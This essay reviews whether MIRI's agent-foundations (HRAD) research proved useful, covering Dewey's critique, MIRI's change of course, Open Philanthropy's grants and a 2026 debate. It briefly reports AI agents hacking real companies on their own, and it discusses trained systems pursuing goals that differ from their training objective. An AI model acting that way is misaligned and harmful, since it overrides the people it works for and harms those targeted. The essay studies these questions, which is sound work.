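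Much of Dewey's 25 percent credence that HRAD would apply to advanced AI came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different from the machine learning of 2017. Suppose, for illustration, that he gave this possibility 30 percent and thought HRAD would apply in half of those cases. Out of 100 cases, HRAD would then apply in 15 of the 30 where AI looked different and in 10 of the other 70. If we rule out the 30, the chance that HRAD applies falls from 25 percent to 10 in 70, or about 14 percent.

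Ngo is more hopeful. He thinks Christiano and MIRI both treated a deep understanding of intelligence mainly as a way to build an aligned AGI from scratch. People might instead use that understanding to align a neural network that developers would have built without it. HRAD could then still matter even though deep learning became the dominant approach to AI. But someone would have to connect the theory to the network, a step Dewey thought would be extremely difficult.

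### Has anyone used the results?

MIRI gave a blunt answer itself a year after Dewey's essay. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, wrote that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction or functional decision theory, and were "not supposed to". (Functional decision theory is MIRI's answer to puzzles like the prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program. It tells an agent to choose as if it were deciding for every copy of its reasoning at once.)

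Soares said the purpose was "deconfusion", which he illustrated with infinity. As a ten-year-old he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, and wondered what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By the age of twenty he could think about it clearly, because he could learn the better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. He valued logical induction for the same reason, since a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements.

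He also described two ways MIRI's ideas might eventually spread. They could spread as interval arithmetic did, which tracks errors by calculating with a lower and an upper bound. For example, the square root of a number between 3.9 and 4.1 is between 1.97 and 2.03. Programmers apply this method directly, and it makes their results more trustworthy but doesn't make their programs faster. Or the ideas could spread as probability theory did. A programmer can build a program that recognizes cats without thinking much about probability, but probability theory was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. If HRAD's influence is of this second kind, someone who looks only for developers applying its theorems could miss it.

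Most of the examples its defenders gave in 2025 and 2026 are of this looser kind. Wyeth called the link between Solomonoff's work and his prediction about language models very loose, and Amin's system only resembles the suggester and verifier of 2014.

Ngo's best example is the idea that a trained system can have goals of its own that differ from its training objective. He thinks this insight was so important that people now struggle to appreciate how new it was. Soares had explained it in 2018 by comparing training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for spreading their genes but produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. In 2019 Garrabrant, Evan Hubinger and three colleagues gave researchers much of their vocabulary for the problem. Developers now test their systems for this problem, as Anthropic did with its fictional dilemmas for Claude.

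This has influenced how people examine deployed systems, and it came partly from people who worked on HRAD. It also fits Yudkowsky's prediction that the useful ideas would look simple. But none of the five results that Open Philanthropy reviewed contains the idea, and the comparison with evolution doesn't require a theorem. The idea supports MIRI's habit of asking basic questions about agents more than its decision to answer them with proofs.

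Another participant in the 2026 discussion listed some theoretical work that seemed promising:

- computational mechanics, which studies what a predictor has to remember about the past
- singular learning theory, which studies how the mathematical structure of a neural network affects what it learns
- the beginnings of a game theory for many agents
- attempts to define an agent using diagrams of cause and effect.

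Ngo counted at least the last two as agent foundations. The participant who listed them said nobody could yet build them into AI systems.

None of these examples shows a developer using a theorem from HRAD to design, explain or repair a deployed AI system, which is the kind of case Dewey was looking for in 2017. Some people in the field say much the same. One is a commenter who appears to be Vladimir Slepnev. He supplied the main result for the work on programs that cooperate after reading each other's code, and Dai suggested him as a possible reviewer in 2017. He wrote that agent foundations doesn't have much connection to aligning the AI systems people are developing now. He considers it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, and dislikes overselling it.

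### Does disuse count against MIRI?

MIRI never expected developers who relied on opaque methods to find much use for its theories. In the 2018 update, Soares wrote that even if researchers made the systems of the time much more robust, an AGI built on similar principles would be "too opaque to align in practice". If he was right, companies could ignore HRAD, build such systems anyway, and be in as much danger as MIRI had warned. The fact that developers ignored HRAD therefore wouldn't show that MIRI was wrong about the need for it.

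The lack of applications is evidence about whether HRAD would help, which is what Dewey and MIRI disagreed about. It is very weak evidence about how dangerous advanced AI is, but they mostly agreed on that.

MIRI's research hasn't yet helped make neural networks safer, although they are now by far the most important AI architecture. This supports the doubts partly because MIRI's early case for the research relied on the claim that solving these problems would help people build safer AI whatever its architecture. Soares also wrote in 2018 that if deep learning was already close to producing AGI, most of the potential impact of MIRI's work would come from applying it directly to systems based on deep learning. That scenario is much closer to the actual situation now than it was in 2018, so by his own account direct applications matter a great deal.

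The best excuse is that hardly anyone has tried tests like those Dewey proposed with AlphaGo and MIRI proposed with a small practical market. We could be fairly confident that the theory doesn't carry over if a hundred teams had tried such tests and failed, but not after so few attempts. This excuse gets weaker with time, though, because researchers who expect a theory to be useful usually try it, and MIRI had several years and a much larger budget to do so.

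### MIRI's own change of course

In 2018 Garrabrant and Demski brought most of HRAD together in "Embedded Agency", an illustrated introduction. "Embedded Agency" covers the problems of an agent that is part of its world, including the risk that the agent's own parts work against each other. MIRI said these problems remained a major focus.

By then, however, MIRI was putting much of its effort into research directions it had started in 2017, based on ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. The most ambitious was to find an alternative to gradient descent that would be just as widely applicable but much easier to understand and align. MIRI didn't expect the alternative to match ordinary machine learning for speed or ease of use. Unlike HRAD, the new research involved writing a lot of software to test the researchers' intuitions, so MIRI could employ good engineers as well as a rare kind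 of mathematician.

The new work was closely related to the older agenda. Soares wrote that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. While working on the new directions, he came across a solution to the original version of the problem behind Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. He said a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually".

MIRI also decided to keep most of its new research secret unless it had a specific reason to publish. It worried that a good theory of safe AI might help people build unsafe AI faster, and it had found that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to consider that risk in advance. Soares admitted that donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support. Secrecy made this considerably harder than it had already been for Open Philanthropy in 2016, when its reviewers could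 at least read the papers.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the part of this secret research that most excited him had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They had been moving too slowly for the time they thought was left before someone built AGI.

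Critics sometimes treat this as MIRI's verdict on HRAD, but the statement was about the attempt to replace gradient descent, and other theoretical work continued. Two of the public projects MIRI found most interesting that year addressed weaknesses in the earlier theory:

- Garrabrant's Cartesian frames don't take the boundary between an agent and its environment as given. The boundary depends on how someone chooses to divide up the situation, so the same theory can describe an agent made of smaller agents.
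- Infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a way to reason when none of the hypotheses under consideration may be true. One of the 2016 advisors had preferred to assume that a system's hypotheses would be wrong somehow.

Kosoy and Appel published a revised version of *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* in the *Journal of Applied Logics* in 2020. It grew out of the unfinished draft that received mixed reviews in 2016, so at least one of the disputed results was eventually accepted by an academic journal.

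In 2024 MIRI turned from technical research to communication and policy because it had come to think alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations team left that year to work independently. Hubinger, who was at MIRI in 2020, had already moved to Anthropic.

Some organizations still want people to do this kind of research. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo reports that Resolution, formerly called Sequent, offered him a research job in agent foundations, then withdrew the offer because it feared that his public political opinions would make it harder to hire others. The episode is weak evidence about HRAD, but Resolution evidently thought the subject was worth funding.

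MIRI's change of course bears out half of Dewey's position. MIRI came to agree that its theoretical research probably wouldn't make AI safe in time, but it never agreed that other research was more promising. In 2020 its leaders were still quite pessimistic about most of the alternatives they had seen, and in 2024 they turned to policy instead of adopting one of them.

### Bigger grants from a doubtful funder

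Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much more money during these years. In February 2019 it supplemented its three-year 2017 grant with $2,652,500 over two years, a figure that includes money added that November. It wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons of funding MIRI much as it had before. This time it set the amount by combining the judgments of a committee on effective altruism support.

The next grant, which MIRI (2020) announced that April, was the largest MIRI had ever received, at $7,703,750 over two years. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) lists $6,243,750 of this and gives the same explanation for the amount. The rest was supposed to come through a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, but Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership and other funders provided the money.

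Together with the first two grants, these come to about $14.6 million in general support. Including the rest of the 2019 grant, MIRI expected $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy in 2020 and 2021. That was roughly 60 percent of MIRI's budget, more than the half Open Philanthropy had been willing to cover in 2017.

These grants are poor evidence that Open Philanthropy changed its mind about HRAD. In 2016 it said that renewal after two years would probably require something new, such as a case for the research that was easier to evaluate. MIRI then made most of its research private, but the grants still grew. Neither grant announcement mentions a new technical review. The committee may have had good reasons for the amounts, but outsiders can't check those reasons as they could check the 2016 reviews.

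### The argument of 2026

In a retrospective published after Open Philanthropy had become Coefficient Giving, Ngo accused it of giving too much weight to prestige. According to Ngo, Karnofsky once dismissed the risk because MIRI lacked impressive endorsements. Ngo blames him more for making a very similar mistake straight afterward, when Karnofsky gave most of the money to prestigious institutions instead of the people who had seen the danger first.

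Ngo compared Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI with its grants to other groups. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley about ten times as much around the same time. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million, and OpenAI $30 million in a deal that gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. MIRI received less than 9 percent of the 2017 total for the three. Ngo thinks that any reasonable policy of betting on unlikely but very valuable successes would have given MIRI more money than it could use.

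He also pointed to a disclosure in Open Philanthropy's account of the OpenAI grant. Amodei and Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI and worked at OpenAI, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. These ties make Dai's 2017 complaint about the narrow range of advisors more serious, though they don't show that anyone judged MIRI's papers unfairly.

Some of Ngo's case is strong. MIRI recognized the problem's importance when most experts weren't interested, and a funder should give it credit for that. But a group can recognize a problem early without having the best approach to solving it. Dewey did credit MIRI for its record, which was one reason his credence was 10 percent and not much lower.

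Ngo's account of Dewey's reasons is also incomplete. He says Dewey mainly objected to HRAD's lack of support among AI researchers, and so deferred to people who didn't yet take the risk seriously. Dewey did cite this lack of support when he considered how much MIRI should grow. But he also doubted the theory would apply to real systems, and he relied most on advisors who took the risk very seriously.

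The later grants weaken the complaint further, because they helped pay for the research that Soares said had largely failed. MIRI spent about $2 million a year around the time of the first grant and more than $7.4 million in 2020, with Open Philanthropy as its largest supporter. An earlier grant of the same size might have gone to different work and done better, but there is no particular reason in the record to expect that.

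Two of the four advisors, Amodei and Christiano, helped bring about the conditions in which they had expected HRAD to be least useful. Amodei led the effort to scale up GPT-3, one of OpenAI's early large language models, and Christiano helped develop the training with human feedback that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. In his second essay, Ngo argues that such work greatly accelerated AI, even though the people doing it described it as safety research.

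Christiano disputes part of this. He opposed scaling up GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, and thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo finds the second claim very doubtful, but he also rejects a journalist's view that only OpenAI could have produced large language models, pointing out that computing power was getting cheaper for everyone. If Ngo is right about that, the advisors may have affected when deep learning took over, but probably not whether it did. Their involvement is a reason to question Open Philanthropy's bet on OpenAI, but it doesn't make HRAD easier to apply to a neural network.

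One commenter thought events had strongly vindicated the outlook Amodei and Christiano shared, and that technical safety research had become surprisingly good. Ngo agreed that this outlook had predicted events well, but found the praise for safety research bizarre after AI agents had hacked real companies on their own.

Dai, who had criticized Open Philanthropy's choice of advisors in 2017, was now more critical of MIRI. He objected that Ngo had left out MIRI's own plan, which was to build a self-improving AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher. He wrote that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more in 2016, it would have been funding an attempt at that plan.

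Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai answered that MIRI had stated it around 2013 and hadn't clearly withdrawn it until much later. He added that Jessica Taylor, who worked there from 2015 to 2017, had told him MIRI was recruiting people for a serious push toward AGI. Dai acknowledged that by 2016 MIRI was moving toward a more limited system that would carry out one decisive task without trying to work out what humanity wants.

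This evidence is suggestive but partly secondhand. MIRI's public statements suggested a somewhat different aim. In its 2018 update, MIRI said it aimed to reach a clear understanding in time to pass it on to whoever would need it before AGI arrived. But MIRI could have hoped both to share its understanding and to build AGI itself, and Ngo, citing Dai's comment, accepted in his second essay that MIRI had been trying to build AGI.

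Ngo still thought it was crucial that MIRI's plan would fail gracefully. The plan began with the theoretical problems, so a team that got stuck on them would never reach the dangerous part. MIRI's later history supports him, because when its most ambitious research fell short, it said so and changed direction. But his defense applies only if the team knows it has failed. A small group that wrongly believed it had solved the problem would have gone on to build the machine, and few outsiders could have found the mistake.
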